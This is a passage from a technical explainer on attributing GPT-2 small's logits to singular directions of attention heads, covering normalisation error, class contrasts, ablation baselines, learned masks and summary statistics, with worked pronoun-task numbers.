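where $L$ and $s$ are the logit difference and scale before the deletion and $L'$ and $s'$ are their values afterwards. Suppose the logit difference is 3, the direction's score is 0.1 and the deletion shrinks the scale by 1%. The remaining 2.9 grows to about 2.93, so the true fall is 0.07 and not 0.1. A direction with a score of zero could shrink the scale by the same amount, and deleting it would raise the logit difference by 0.03. Dividing a head into smaller directions doesn't necessarily make the problem relatively smaller, since the score and the change in scale both shrink with the write.

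Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the discrepancy for whole heads in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they compared each head's fixed-scale score with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed the scale. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

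That figure probably overstates the error for a task score. Baroni and colleagues measured a single token's logit, which includes whatever the model adds to every token's logit, so it can be far larger than the difference between two plausible answers. The indirect term is proportional to the quantity that remains after the deletion, so it can be far larger too.

Baroni and colleagues also eliminated the error by fine-tuning GPT-2 small for 300 steps while replacing each normalisation scale with a constant. Scores in the altered model are exact, but they apply to a slightly different network, whose loss on held-out web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned with its normalisation intact.

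Fixed-scale scores add up exactly to the logit difference, so they can be used to divide it into parts. Measuring the effect of removing a direction requires recomputing the scale, and the separate effects then no longer add up to the total.

Neither version divides up the answer's probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) notes that the contributions in direct logit attribution add up only in logits, and gives a method for dividing a probability exactly among the layers by integrating through the softmax. The same contribution in logits can change the probability by very different amounts. If we consider only the two answers, an extra 0.5 logits raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%.

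### Logit receptors

A logit receptor, the name that Ahmad and colleagues give to a write vector's scores over the vocabulary, depends only on the weights. The prompt sets how strongly, and with which sign, the head applies it. In their formula, direction $k$ of a head adds

$$\sigma_k\,(\nu \cdot u_k)\; v_k^\top W_U$$

to the logits, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, so its values are not yet in logits. Folding the gain into the unembedding and centring the write vector leaves only the division by $s$.

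The task score uses only the receptor's entries for the correct and wrong answers, but activating the direction changes logits across the receptor's whole pattern. In head 10.9, the direction with the largest singular value has "her", "she", "She", "herself" and "hers" as its top tokens. Activating it raises all of their logits in fixed proportions, so other parts of the model presumably have to select "she" after "isn't". A negative activation reverses the pattern and lowers them all.

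The receptors overlap far more than Ahmad and colleagues suggest by describing them as fixed basis vectors. GPT-2 small has 9,360 OV directions in a 768-dimensional stream, so most of them must be mixtures of others. Even within one head, where the write vectors are at right angles, different directions can have similar token patterns. The second direction of head 10.9 has almost the same top tokens as the first, "her", "she", "herself" and "She". This is possible because two write vectors at right angles to each other can both have a sizeable component along the unembedding vector for "she".

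### A worked example with pronouns

Ahmad and colleagues report singular values and mean activation coefficients for eight pronoun-related directions, separately for "he" and "she" prompts. Multiplying a direction's singular value by its mean activation coefficient gives a write coefficient, the signed length of the vector the direction writes.

The first direction of head 10.9 has a singular value of 9.15 and a mean activation of $-0.273$ on "he" prompts and $+0.652$ on "she" prompts. Its write coefficient therefore rises from $9.15 \times (-0.273) = -2.50$ to $9.15 \times 0.652 = +5.97$. The first direction of head 11.7 has a much larger singular value, 22.07, but its mean activation rises only from 0.755 to 0.774, so its write coefficient rises only from 16.66 to 17.08. The table gives the same calculation for six of the eight directions, with each head's directions ranked by singular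 value.

| Head | Rank | Some top tokens | Singular value | Write on "he" prompts | Write on "she" prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 | 1 | her, she | 9.15 | −2.50 | +5.97 | +8.46 |
| 10.9 | 2 | her, she | 7.87 | −1.90 | +4.03 | +5.93 |
| 9.7 | 2 | His, his, He | 8.87 | +1.02 | −4.02 | −5.04 |
| 11.8 | 7 | his, His, him | 6.52 | +0.87 | −2.69 | −3.56 |
| 9.7 | 1 | their, they | 9.23 | −3.08 | −1.61 | +1.48 |
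| 11.7 | 1 | herself, Her, her | 22.07 | +16.66 | +17.08 | +0.42 |

Converting these numbers to logits requires the final scale and the dot products between the write vectors and the readout direction, but Ahmad and colleagues list neither. A direction with a change of 5 could matter more to the task than one with a change of 8 if its write vector aligned more closely with the readout direction. The top tokens suggest the sign of the dot product but not its size, since a direction whose top tokens are all feminine could still raise "he" nearly as much as "she".

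The table shows how each direction's activation varies with the prompt. For the first direction of head 10.9, the gap between the two mean activations is more than 20 times the standard deviation within either group (about 0.04), so the activation alone almost certainly separates "he" prompts from "she" prompts. In head 11.7, the gap is about one standard deviation, and the two groups overlap heavily.

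The directions associated with "he" are also more active on "she" prompts. The second direction of head 9.7 writes 1.02 units towards "His" and "He" when "he" is correct, but 4.02 units away from them when "she" is correct. A reader who saw only its token list would expect it to be active mainly on "he" prompts.

### Raw contribution and class contrast

The calculation uses the same readout direction, "he" minus "she", for every prompt. A singular direction's raw contribution is the amount it adds to that logit difference on a given prompt. Its class contrast is its average contribution on "he" prompts minus its average contribution on "she" prompts.

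The raw contribution helps explain why the model produced its logits on one prompt, including any part that doesn't depend on the right answer. The class contrast isolates the part that changes with the right answer, so it is the measure to use for finding directions that help the model tell the two cases apart. The first direction of head 11.7 could have the largest raw contribution in the table but one of the smallest contrasts.

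Suppose the write vectors of the head 11.7 and head 10.9 directions favour "she" over "he" equally, so that we can measure both directions' contributions in units of that shared alignment. The head 11.7 direction helps the correct answer by 17.08 on "she" prompts and hurts it by 16.66 on "he" prompts, so with equal numbers of each it helps by 0.21 on average. The head 10.9 direction helps on both kinds of prompt, by 5.97 and 2.50, and its average of 4.23 is about 20 times as large.

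This is a general result when there are two fixed answers. Let $C_{\text{he}}$ and $C_{\text{she}}$ be a direction's mean contributions to "he" minus "she" on the two kinds of prompt. On "she" prompts, the contribution to the correct answer is the negative of this. Over a balanced set of prompts, the average contribution to the correct answer is therefore

$$\frac{C_{\text{he}} - C_{\text{she}}}{2}$$

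which is half the class contrast. Anyone who averages "correct minus wrong" scores over balanced prompts has already cancelled the constant part, whereas averaging "he minus she" scores leaves it in.

A low class contrast doesn't make a direction safe to remove. The model's mean logit differences are similar on "he" and "she" prompts, so if one direction pushes strongly towards "she" on every prompt, something else must push back towards "he". Deleting that direction could therefore tilt the model's answers towards "he", even though the learned masks in the next section give it almost no weight.

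Such a large constant part may come from attention to the first token. In an unmodified GPT-2 model, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token attracted at least 30% of the attention in 55% of heads. Because the first token's state cannot depend on later tokens, a head that attends mostly to it receives nearly the same input on all prompts that begin with the same token.

The final scale $s$ may differ between the two classes, which complicates comparing their contributions. The write coefficient in head 11.7 rises by only 2.5% from "he" to "she" prompts. The contrast in contributions would vanish if $s$ were also 2.5% larger on "she" prompts, and would roughly double if $s$ were 2.5% smaller. For a direction with a large constant part, it is worth comparing the activation coefficients as well as the contributions.

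In IOI, one can build a class contrast by keeping the names and swapping their roles. In the prompt about Mary and John, changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Scoring both prompts along "Mary" minus "John" removes any constant preference for one name.

### Scoring retrieval heads by source token

A direction's activation coefficient combines where the head attends with what it reads there. A head could have a weak activation because it barely attends to the relevant token, or because the token contains little of what the direction detects. To tell these apart, one can split the head's write by source token. Gema and colleagues do this for whole heads. For each token $j$ in the context, they compute

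$$\phi_j = a_j\,(z_j \cdot w_y)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight, $z_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to token $j$, and $w_y$ is the unembedding vector of the correct answer. The dot product measures how much of the content points towards the answer.

Gema and colleagues use the score to find retrieval heads, which bring information from a long context into the answer. Earlier methods looked mainly at attention and gave high scores to heads that attended to the same token the model then produced. Those methods work less well when the answer has to be inferred. In one illustration, the answer is "Yuki" and the relevant passage mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head attends to "Eiffel Tower" with a weight of 0.30, but its output is at right angles to the "Yuki" direction and contributes nothing. Another attends with a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. The top head's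 score under the older token-matching method fell from 0.97 on questions that only required copying to 0.03 on a benchmark of questions that required inference.

The full score, called LOCOS, adds up $\phi_j$ over the relevant passage and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve average tokens from the rest contribute $58.3 \times 12/2988 = 0.23$, so the score is about 4.5. The raw total of 63 would mostly reflect text unrelated to the question.

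This contrast removes contributions that don't depend on where the head attends, while a class contrast removes those that are the same whichever answer is right. The two can give different results. For example, a head that responds to the passage by raising the logits of all first names equally would score well on LOCOS, because the method uses the answer's own logit rather than its difference from a competing name's. Gema and colleagues also leave out the final scale. This barely affects how heads rank within one generation step, but it changes how much weight each step gets in the average.

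*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also uses these per-token terms for whole heads. It sums them separately over two parts of a prompt to compare how much each part contributes to the next token's logit.

Splitting by source token and splitting by singular direction divide the same head output in different ways, so one can do both at once. Bias terms aside, the contribution of direction $k$ from token $j$ is

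$$c_{k,j} = \frac{\sigma_k\, a_j\,(x_j \cdot u_k)(\bar v_k \cdot r)}{s}$$

with the entry for the constant 1 left out of $u_k$. Adding over tokens gives the direction's score, and adding over directions gives the token's. For head 11.7, such a table would show directly whether its constant push comes from the first token.

Gema and colleagues tested their score by disabling the top-ranked heads. They replaced each head's query vector with an average one, so the head attends almost evenly to the whole context. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads cut the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the 50 heads chosen by the best token-matching method left the overlap at 0.292, and disabling random heads barely changed it. The model's recall of memorised facts and its simple arithmetic stayed near normal.

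To test how much it helps to include what each head writes, a baseline computed the same passage contrast from attention weights alone. Disabling the heads LOCOS selected did more damage in three of six models, the two methods were comparable in two, and the baseline did better in Gemma-3-27B when 20 or more heads were disabled. Attention therefore accounts for a good deal of the result.

The method risks circularity because it picks heads that write towards the answer and then shows that disabling them hurts the answer. Gema and colleagues respond by disabling the lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as contributing strongly to the answer from elsewhere in the text, and find almost no damage. This control is weaker than it sounds because a head also gets a negative score if it writes against the answer from the relevant passage, and disabling such a head should not hurt. The results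 on other tasks are more persuasive. MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, played no part in choosing the heads, yet disabling the same 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy on it from 0.55 to 0.08.

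## Testing directions by swapping, removing and masking them

The contribution formula uses numbers from an ordinary run of the model. To test a score, one changes the direction's activation coefficient and sees how the logits respond. If a prompt activates direction $k$ by $a$ and the experimenter puts $a'$ in its place, the direction's write changes by

$$\Delta_k = \sigma_k\,(a' - a)\,v_k$$

The result depends on the replacement value and on where in the network the change is made. A change at the head's output can affect all later layers, so the resulting change in the logit difference is the total effect. If the change is made at the final residual stream, after every layer, the test measures only the direct contribution.

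### Zero, mean and opposite-class replacement

The simplest replacement for a direction's activation is zero, which removes the direction's output entirely. Mean replacement uses the direction's average activation over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and the current prompt's deviation from that average. For both a head and a single direction, zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the deviation.

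Opposite-class replacement sets the direction's activation to its average on prompts with the other answer. On a "he" prompt, this replaces the direction's usual evidence for "he" with its usual evidence for "she". The table shows all three replacements for two of the pronoun directions from the previous section, calculated from the singular values and mean activations reported by Ahmad and colleagues. Both directions have feminine top tokens, so a positive change presumably favours "she".

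| Direction | Replacement value | Change in write on "he" prompts | Change in write on "she" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10.9, first | Zero | +2.50 | −5.97 |
| Head 10.9, first | Mean of both classes | +4.23 | −4.23 |
| Head 10.9, first | Opposite class | +8.46 | −8.46 |
| Head 11.7, first | Zero | −16.66 | −17.08 |
| Head 11.7, first | Mean of both classes | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| Head 11.7, first | Opposite class | +0.42 | −0.42 |

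In head 10.9, every replacement hurts the right answer on both kinds of prompt, by varying amounts. In head 11.7, the result depends on the replacement. Zeroing the direction removes a large push towards "she" on every prompt, which would help "he" prompts and hurt "she" prompts. Swapping in the other class's activation changes almost nothing. The direction therefore looks important when zeroed and irrelevant when swapped. Both measurements are correct, because zeroing tests whether the logits depend on the write at all, while swapping tests whether they depend on the part that varies with the answer.

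Mean replacement makes exactly half as large a change as an opposite-class swap when the reference set has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt. With a different reference set, such as ordinary web text, the mean could lie anywhere, even outside the range between the two classes.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Zeroing a direction from an augmented matrix also deletes a share of the biases, and that share depends on the convention for including them. *Thinking Sparks!* still used zero replacement, because the versions of mean replacement it tried often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs those heads when the test is complete removal.

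Resampling replaces the activation with its value on another prompt, often a matched prompt with a different answer. Unlike a class average, it keeps the natural spread of activations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also describes optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that damages the model's predictions least. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) places zero, mean and resampled values on one scale, from the prompt's own activation to that of its opposite-class partner.

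These choices matter most when an experimenter keeps a few components and replaces everything else. In one such test, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the same circuit preserved 33% of a model's predictions with zero replacement but 3% with resampling. Much of a model lowers the logit of the token it predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes this effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. A circuit can therefore look sufficient under zero replacement even if it contributes little to the prediction.

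### Why the reference point matters at the last layer

Head 11.7 shows the problem with setting a direction to zero, for one direction of one head. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) derives a more general version for the final residual stream. Its operation differs slightly from removing a singular direction's write, because it removes the final state's whole component along a unit vector $u$, whichever heads and MLPs wrote it.

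The models they study divide the final state $h$ by its root mean square and do not subtract the mean. In that case the logits after removal are exactly

$$\ell(h - (h \cdot u)\,u) = \tau\,\big[\,\ell(h) - \sqrt{d}\;\kappa\, f\,\big]$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream, and $\kappa$ is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $u$. The vector $f$, the logit receptor of $u$, is $u$ passed through the final gain and the unembedding. The factor $\tau = 1/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ appears because the removal shortens the state and the normalisation then stretches what remains. This factor multiplies every logit equally, so it cannot change which token has the highest logit.

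Removing a direction at the last layer therefore subtracts a fixed pattern of logits whose strength varies from prompt to prompt. The formula predicted the edited model's first output token on 96.1% of prompts across eight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

The difficulty is that $\kappa$ measures an angle from the origin, while final states cluster far from it, around an average direction that most of them share. If $u$ has some overlap with that average, $\kappa$ is far from zero even on prompts unrelated to whatever $u$ is supposed to represent.

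For example, suppose ordinary prompts give a final state of $(10, 0)$ and prompts with some behaviour give $(11.2, 1.6)$. The direction from the first state to the second is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The ordinary state has a component of 6 along $u$, and the other has a component of 8. Plain removal therefore subtracts 6 units of $u$ from the state without the behaviour and 8 from the state with it, so most of the edit is unrelated to the difference between them.

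There are two ways to fix this. The first keeps the direction but measures from the ordinary prompts' average of 6, which Dang and Ngo call an offset. The edit then leaves $(10, 0)$ unchanged and subtracts 2 units from the other state, moving it exactly to $(10, 0)$. The second centres the direction by removing its overlap with the shared average. Here that turns $u$ into $(0, 1)$, and the edit subtracts nothing from the ordinary state and 1.6 units from the other.

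The two repairs give different results when ordinary states vary along the shared average. A state of $(11, 0)$ has a component of 6.6 along the original $u$, so the offset version mistakenly subtracts 0.6 units from it, while the centred version leaves it unchanged. But the offset version has a stronger effect when the behaviour is present, by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\omega^2}$, where $\omega$ is the overlap between $u$ and the shared average. In the example, $\omega$ is 0.6 and the factor is 1.25.

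Dang and Ngo found the same trade-off in practice. On the three models with the largest overlaps, the offset changed answers to ordinary prompts more often than centring did, by 39 to 46 percentage points. Plain removal could be much worse than either. In Gemma-2-9B, it made half of the outputs degenerate into repetition, compared with 1% for centring.

For a singular direction, mean replacement is the counterpart of the offset, and it changes the activation but not the write vector. Centring would change the write vector, which would no longer be a singular vector of the matrix. The exact formula applies only to edits made after the last layer, when decoding always picks the top token. The effects of earlier edits pass through attention and MLPs, and no closed formula describes the result.

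### Swapping the pronoun directions

Ahmad and colleagues tested opposite-class replacement on the pronoun task, using 150 prompts where "he" is correct and 156 where "she" is. For each gender-related OV direction with a high mask weight, they recorded the mean activation on each kind of prompt. They then ran the model on a prompt, computed how far each direction's activation was from its mean for the opposite class, and added the corresponding change in the direction's output to the final residual stream. They then recomputed the normalisation and the logits.

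They also multiplied the change by an amplification factor of up to 20. At a factor of 1, the directions write what they would on an average prompt of the other class. Larger factors overshoot that average. On a typical "he" prompt, for instance, a factor of 2 moves the activation of head 10.9's first direction from −0.273 to 1.58, and a factor of 20 moves it to 18.2, 28 times the average for "she".

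The table gives the mean logit difference (correct pronoun minus wrong one) after each swap. The percentages are flip rates, the share of the model's originally correct predictions that switched to the wrong pronoun.

| Directions swapped | Prompts | No swap | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender directions | "he" | +2.53 | −1.10 (83.5%) | −3.82 (100%) | −11.80 (100%) | −42.31 (100%) |
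| All gender directions | "she" | +2.84 | +1.01 (4.7%) | −1.73 (67.0%) | −9.87 (100%) | −40.82 (100%) |
| Masculine only | "he" | +2.53 | +0.60 (8.9%) | −0.44 (43.0%) | −3.53 (100%) | −18.15 (100%) |
| Feminine only | "she" | +2.84 | +2.05 (2.8%) | +0.35 (12.3%) | −4.75 (99.1%) | −27.59 (100%) |

Ahmad and colleagues write in their main text that the interventions flip pronoun predictions with perfect accuracy, which is true of the amplified versions. At natural strength, swapping every gender direction flipped most "he" predictions but hardly any "she" predictions.

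The paper's summary of the results at a factor of 20 also has two wrong entries. It lists changes of −21.38 for the masculine swap and −19.93 for the feminine one, but the means in the table above are −20.68 and −30.43. With the correct values, the feminine swap has the larger effect instead of the masculine one.

### A constant shift in the swap results

The gap between 83.5% and 4.7% looks like a finding about gender, but it is probably mostly an artifact.

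On average, the edit to a "he" prompt is the exact reverse of the edit to a "she" prompt, because each moves the activations from one class mean to the other. The correct pronoun should therefore lose about the same amount in both cases. In the table, it loses 3.63 on "he" prompts and 1.83 on "she" prompts. But when the factor increases from 1 to 2, the further losses are nearly equal, as expected, at 2.72 and 2.74.

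The edit grows in proportion to the factor, and at low factors the final normalisation should barely change. So one can draw a line through the results at factors 1 and 2 and extend it back to 0, where there is no edit and the result should equal the baseline:

| Directions swapped | Prompts | Reported baseline | Line extended to factor 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All gender directions | "he" | 2.53 | 1.62 | −0.91 |
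| Masculine only | "he" | 2.53 | 1.64 | −0.89 |
| All gender directions | "she" | 2.84 | 3.75 | +0.91 |
| Feminine only | "she" | 2.84 | 3.75 | +0.91 |

All four experiments show the same shift of about 0.9 logits towards "she", whichever directions were swapped and however strongly, so the swap can't have caused it. The most likely explanation is that the calculations of the edited and unedited logits treat a constant differently. For example, one may include a bias from the final layer normalisation that the other leaves out.

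If the error is in the edited logits, a swap at natural strength actually brings both groups to a logit difference near zero (−0.19 for "he" and +0.10 for "she"), and about half of each group would flip. If the error is in the baseline, the flip rates are correct, but the model favours "she" more than the baseline indicates. An error in the edited logits seems more likely, because they come from a separate calculation, while the baseline comes directly from the model.

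The slope is useful whichever is right. A swap at natural strength reduces the correct pronoun's lead by about 2.7 logits, which is the combined class contrast of the swapped directions. On average, these directions contribute half of that, about 1.4 logits, to the correct answer. The baseline lead, averaged over both kinds of prompt, is also about 2.7 logits, so these few directions supply roughly half of it.

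In the partial swaps, the loss is 1.04 logits per unit of amplification for the masculine directions and 1.70 for the feminine ones, which add up to the 2.74 for the full swap. Suppose the masculine set consists of the "his" directions in heads 9.7 and 11.8, and the feminine set consists of the first two directions of head 10.9. The writes change between classes by a total of 8.60 units in the masculine set and 14.39 in the feminine set, which gives 0.12 logits per unit of write for both. The first direction of head 10.9 would then have a class contrast of about one logit.

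At large factors, the drop grows less than proportionally. At a factor of 20, the full swap causes a drop of 44.8 logits on "he" prompts, whereas 20 times the initial slope would be about 54. An edit this large increases the final scale, which shrinks every contribution.

Amplification can also push a prompt the wrong way. The model originally predicted "he" on a few "she" prompts (probably only six, judging by the percentages). The full swap turned a third of those predictions into "she" at a factor of 5 or more, but none at a factor of 1. These prompts' activations had probably already passed the "he" average, so the swap would move them back towards it, and multiplying that change several times would carry them well past it to the "she" side.

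### The swap tests only the direct path

Ahmad and colleagues present the swap as causal evidence that these directions control pronoun prediction. The edit does change the prediction, but they apply it to the final residual stream, after every head and MLP has run. Normally, the layer 9 MLP and everything in layers 10 and 11 can use the output of head 9.7. In the experiment, these components run on the original activations, and the altered output goes directly to the unembedding.

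When the final scale is held fixed, the contribution formula already predicts the result of such an edit for every prompt. The swap confirms that the logits respond as predicted and measures how much they respond, but it doesn't show whether a later layer would amplify or cancel the change. Testing that would require adding the same change at the output of each head and rerunning the remaining layers.

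### Learning a weight for every direction

Swapping requires a list of directions to swap. Ahmad and colleagues get theirs by training a mask, a set of weights that determines how much of each direction the model keeps. They train a separate mask for each task:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, a small change that leads to a different answer. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the activations.
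2. Decompose every query-key, OV, MLP input and MLP output matrix, and give each singular direction a weight $m_k$ between 0 and 1.
3. Run the model on the original prompt. In the OV and MLP matrices, each direction uses a blend of its original and corrupted activations. With $x$ as the matrix's input in the current run and $x'$ as its stored corrupted input, the direction's output is

$$\sigma_k\,\big[\,m_k\,(x \cdot u_k) + (1 - m_k)\,(x' \cdot u_k)\,\big]\,v_k$$

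4. Compare the resulting predictions $p_m$ with the intact model's predictions $p$, and add a penalty for the weights used:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p \,\|\, p_m\,\big] + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce this total, leaving the model's own parameters frozen. Repeat until performance on held-out prompts stops improving.

The first term is the KL divergence, which is zero when the masked model's predictions match the original's exactly. The second is an L1 penalty, which grows by the same amount for every unit of weight and so tends to push unneeded weights all the way to zero. Ahmad and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00015, so, roughly, a direction keeps a weight of 1 only if including it lowers the KL divergence by more than 0.00015.

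Replacing the masked parts with corrupted activations is a form of resampling. Each matrix still outputs vectors of a realistic size, and the masked model cannot perform better just because opposing components are gone, as it could if they were replaced with zeros.

For query-key matrices, Ahmad and colleagues instead scale each direction by its weight and put nothing in its place. A head has only one softmax, and they argue that mixing in similarity scores from corrupted tokens would interfere with the genuine ones and might lead training to discard useful directions. Query-key weights therefore aren't really comparable with OV and MLP weights, because a query-key weight near zero means that the model could do the task without the direction, while an OV or MLP weight near zero means that it could do the task with the direction's activation from another prompt.

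The masked model runs from start to finish, so every change affects later layers. The mask weights therefore reflect total effects, including those that direct contributions miss. They also depend on one another, because training adjusts them all at once.

### How much the masks preserve

The masks were trained on 1,000 prompts each for IOI and pronouns, and 2,000 for greater-than. This table gives the results on GPT-2 small. The first three columns describe the mask's size, where a direction counts as kept if its weight exceeds 0.01.

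| Task | Removed, of non-zero directions | Removed, of all directions | Kept (approx.) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.32% | 98.66% | 3,200 | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Greater-than | 95.21% | 99.26% | 1,800 | 0.23 ± 0.03 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| Pronouns | 96.81% | 99.51% | 1,200 | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.07 |

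The pronoun mask does best. It keeps about 3% of the non-zero directions, and the masked model loses two points of accuracy. On IOI, the masked model loses nine points.

Ahmad and colleagues write that pruning has minimal impact on greater-than as well, which is hard to reconcile with an exact match of 0.33. Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and original models have the same top token, which would mean the masked model picked a different token on about two thirds of prompts. This may not be a serious failure, because dozens of years are valid on a typical prompt and a small shift in probability could change which of them ranks first. The KL divergence is also close to the one for IOI. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the masked model still picks a later year, which is what the task requires.

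Even the pronoun mask keeps about 1,200 directions across 12 layers, or around 100 per layer, so describing the masks as activating "only a handful of directions per layer" also exaggerates their sparsity. The few OV directions in the swap experiment contribute about half of the direct logit difference, but reproducing the model's full predictions takes hundreds more, including the query-key and MLP directions that determine when those few become active.

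Ahmad and colleagues compared the learned selection with two baselines, one that kept the directions with the largest singular values and one that kept a random selection. They report that the learned selection had a substantially lower KL divergence than either, but give no figures. The result supports the earlier point that a large singular value doesn't make a direction relevant to a task. It is a weak test of the masks, because they were trained to minimise KL divergence and neither baseline used information about the task. Keeping the directions with the largest class contrasts would have been a more demanding baseline and would have taken little more computation.

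The heads that the IOI mask selects provide better support. The mask gave higher average weights to the query-key directions of name mover heads, backup name movers and negative name movers than to those of other kinds of head. Wang and colleagues had identified these heads by a different method, and the mask's training did not use their findings.

### Why a mask can reject a direction with a large score

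The mask gives the first direction of head 11.7 a weight of only 0.000013, despite its large singular value and feminine top tokens.

The blending formula explains this. If the corrupted prompt has the opposite gender, replacing the whole activation changes the direction's write by only about 0.4 units, which barely affects the predictions. A weight of 1 would still be penalized, so training lowers the weight.

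The direction's raw contribution could nonetheless be large. If its write vector aligns with the readout direction about as well as those in head 10.9, at 0.12 logits per unit, it would add about 2 logits in favour of "she" on every prompt, equal to most of the model's average lead for the correct pronoun. The masked model still receives this contribution, because the corrupted run supplies it.

By contrast, the first direction of head 10.9 has a weight of 1.00, and the second has a weight of 0.82. The outputs of both directions differ sharply between the classes, so corrupted activations would supply evidence for the wrong pronoun.

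How much a direction's write changes does not always predict its mask weight. The 31st direction of head 6.3, whose top tokens include "they" and "Them", changes by just 0.38 units between "he" and "she" prompts, slightly less than the direction in head 11.7, yet the mask gives it the full weight of 1.00. Its activation separates the two classes more cleanly, with a gap of about 3.5 standard deviations compared with one for head 11.7. It also writes in layer 6, so five more layers can use the signal. A direct contribution score would rate both directions as nearly useless for telling the classes apart, which may be a mistake for head 6.3.

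Masks can also discard a direction because another one carries similar information. In the greater-than task, Ahmad and colleagues checked how often each query-key direction in head 9.1 gave its highest score to the two-digit year token. The 26th direction did so in 90.9% of prompts but got a mask weight of 0.00003, while the 59th did so in 81.8% and got 1.00. In head 6.9, the seventh direction picked the year in 83.3% of prompts and also got a weight near zero, while the 20th picked it in 66.7% and got 0.99. The penalty favors keeping only some of the directions that carry similar information. Which ones remain may depend on small differences in how strongly they write, or on chance variation in training.

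A mask trained on one type of corruption also may not work under another. Adversarial parameter decomposition, a method from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, addresses this by training simple components of the weights instead of using the singular vectors. It trains them so that the model keeps its behaviour when many of them are ablated, including in combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. This requirement is stricter than finding one set of weights that works, but the method loses the main convenience of singular value decomposition, which needs no training.

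### Subspace Contribution Analysis

Subspace Contribution Analysis, Xue and Andrzejak's method in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, measures each singular direction of an MLP matrix separately instead of learning a mask. This avoids the competition between weights that can make a mask drop one of two similar directions.

The meaning of a direction's separately measured contribution depends on which MLP matrix the direction comes from. Removing a direction from an output matrix subtracts one vector from the residual stream, so the direct effects of several removals add up if the final scale stays fixed. Removing a direction from an input matrix changes the signals to many neurons before the nonlinearity. If two directions both help to switch on the same neuron, removing either one might turn it off. Each would then seem responsible for the neuron's whole output, and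 their separate contributions would add up to more than the effect of removing both.

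## Summarising the scores: mean, maximum and count above a threshold

GPT-2 small has 18,576 singular directions that write to the residual stream, and Ahmad and colleagues ran their swap experiment on 306 pronoun prompts. Scoring every direction on every prompt would produce about 5.7 million numbers. To use them, one has to summarise them over prompts, to get one number per direction, and again over directions, to get one number per head, layer or model.

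The same five summaries apply to both reductions. In this table, $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are either one direction's scores on $n$ prompts or $n$ directions' scores on one prompt.

| Summary | Definition | Lost when reducing over prompts | Lost when reducing over directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum c_i$ | Whether the effect is steady, rare or changes sign | Cancellation between directions |
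| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert c_i\rvert$ | Whether the direction helps or hurts | Whether the head helps or hurts |
| Maximum | $\max c_i$ | Every prompt but one | Every direction but one |
| Count above $t$ | Number of $c_i > t$ | How far scores fall from $t$ | The same, and all negative scores |
| Share of the total | Sum over a chosen few, divided by $\sum c_i$ | The size of the total | The size of the total, and cancellation in the rest |

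The maximum and the count above a threshold can depend on whether the scores are averaged over prompts before or after they are summarised over directions. Suppose one direction scores 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and another direction does the reverse. Averaging over prompts first gives both directions 0.5, so the maximum is 0.5 and no direction passes a threshold of 0.6. Summarising over directions first gives a maximum of 1 on each prompt, and one direction passes the threshold each time. Sums and means are the same in either order.

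### One direction over many prompts

A direction that adds 0.2 logits on every prompt has a mean score of 0.2. So does one that adds 2 logits on a tenth of prompts and nothing on the rest, and so does one that adds 1.2 on 60% of prompts and subtracts 1.3 on the other 40%. The mean absolute value is 1.24 for the third direction but still 0.2 for the first two. The maximum, or a count of prompts above some threshold, distinguishes those two.

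Some variation of this kind is inevitable when the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. In IOI, a direction that writes towards "Mary" can help when Mary is the answer, does little when neither name is Mary, and hurts when Mary is the wrong answer. Its average over prompts with 100 different names could be close to zero even if its head is one of the most useful in the model. For such tasks, it is better to average over prompts with the same answer and look at how much the averages differ between answers.

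With the final scale fixed, a singular direction's direct effect on the logits can vary only in size and sign, because its write vector always has the same token scores. Its total effect can vary much more. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, in many contexts, and recorded how the logits changed. Few features changed them in a consistent direction. Features tied to fixed facts, such as which country a city is in, had more structured effects than features tied to operations like copying. The effects of the operation features mostly scattered, as one would expect if the affected token depends on what the model is copying. A mean over contexts would describe such a feature badly, even if it matters on every prompt.

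### Two heads with the same total

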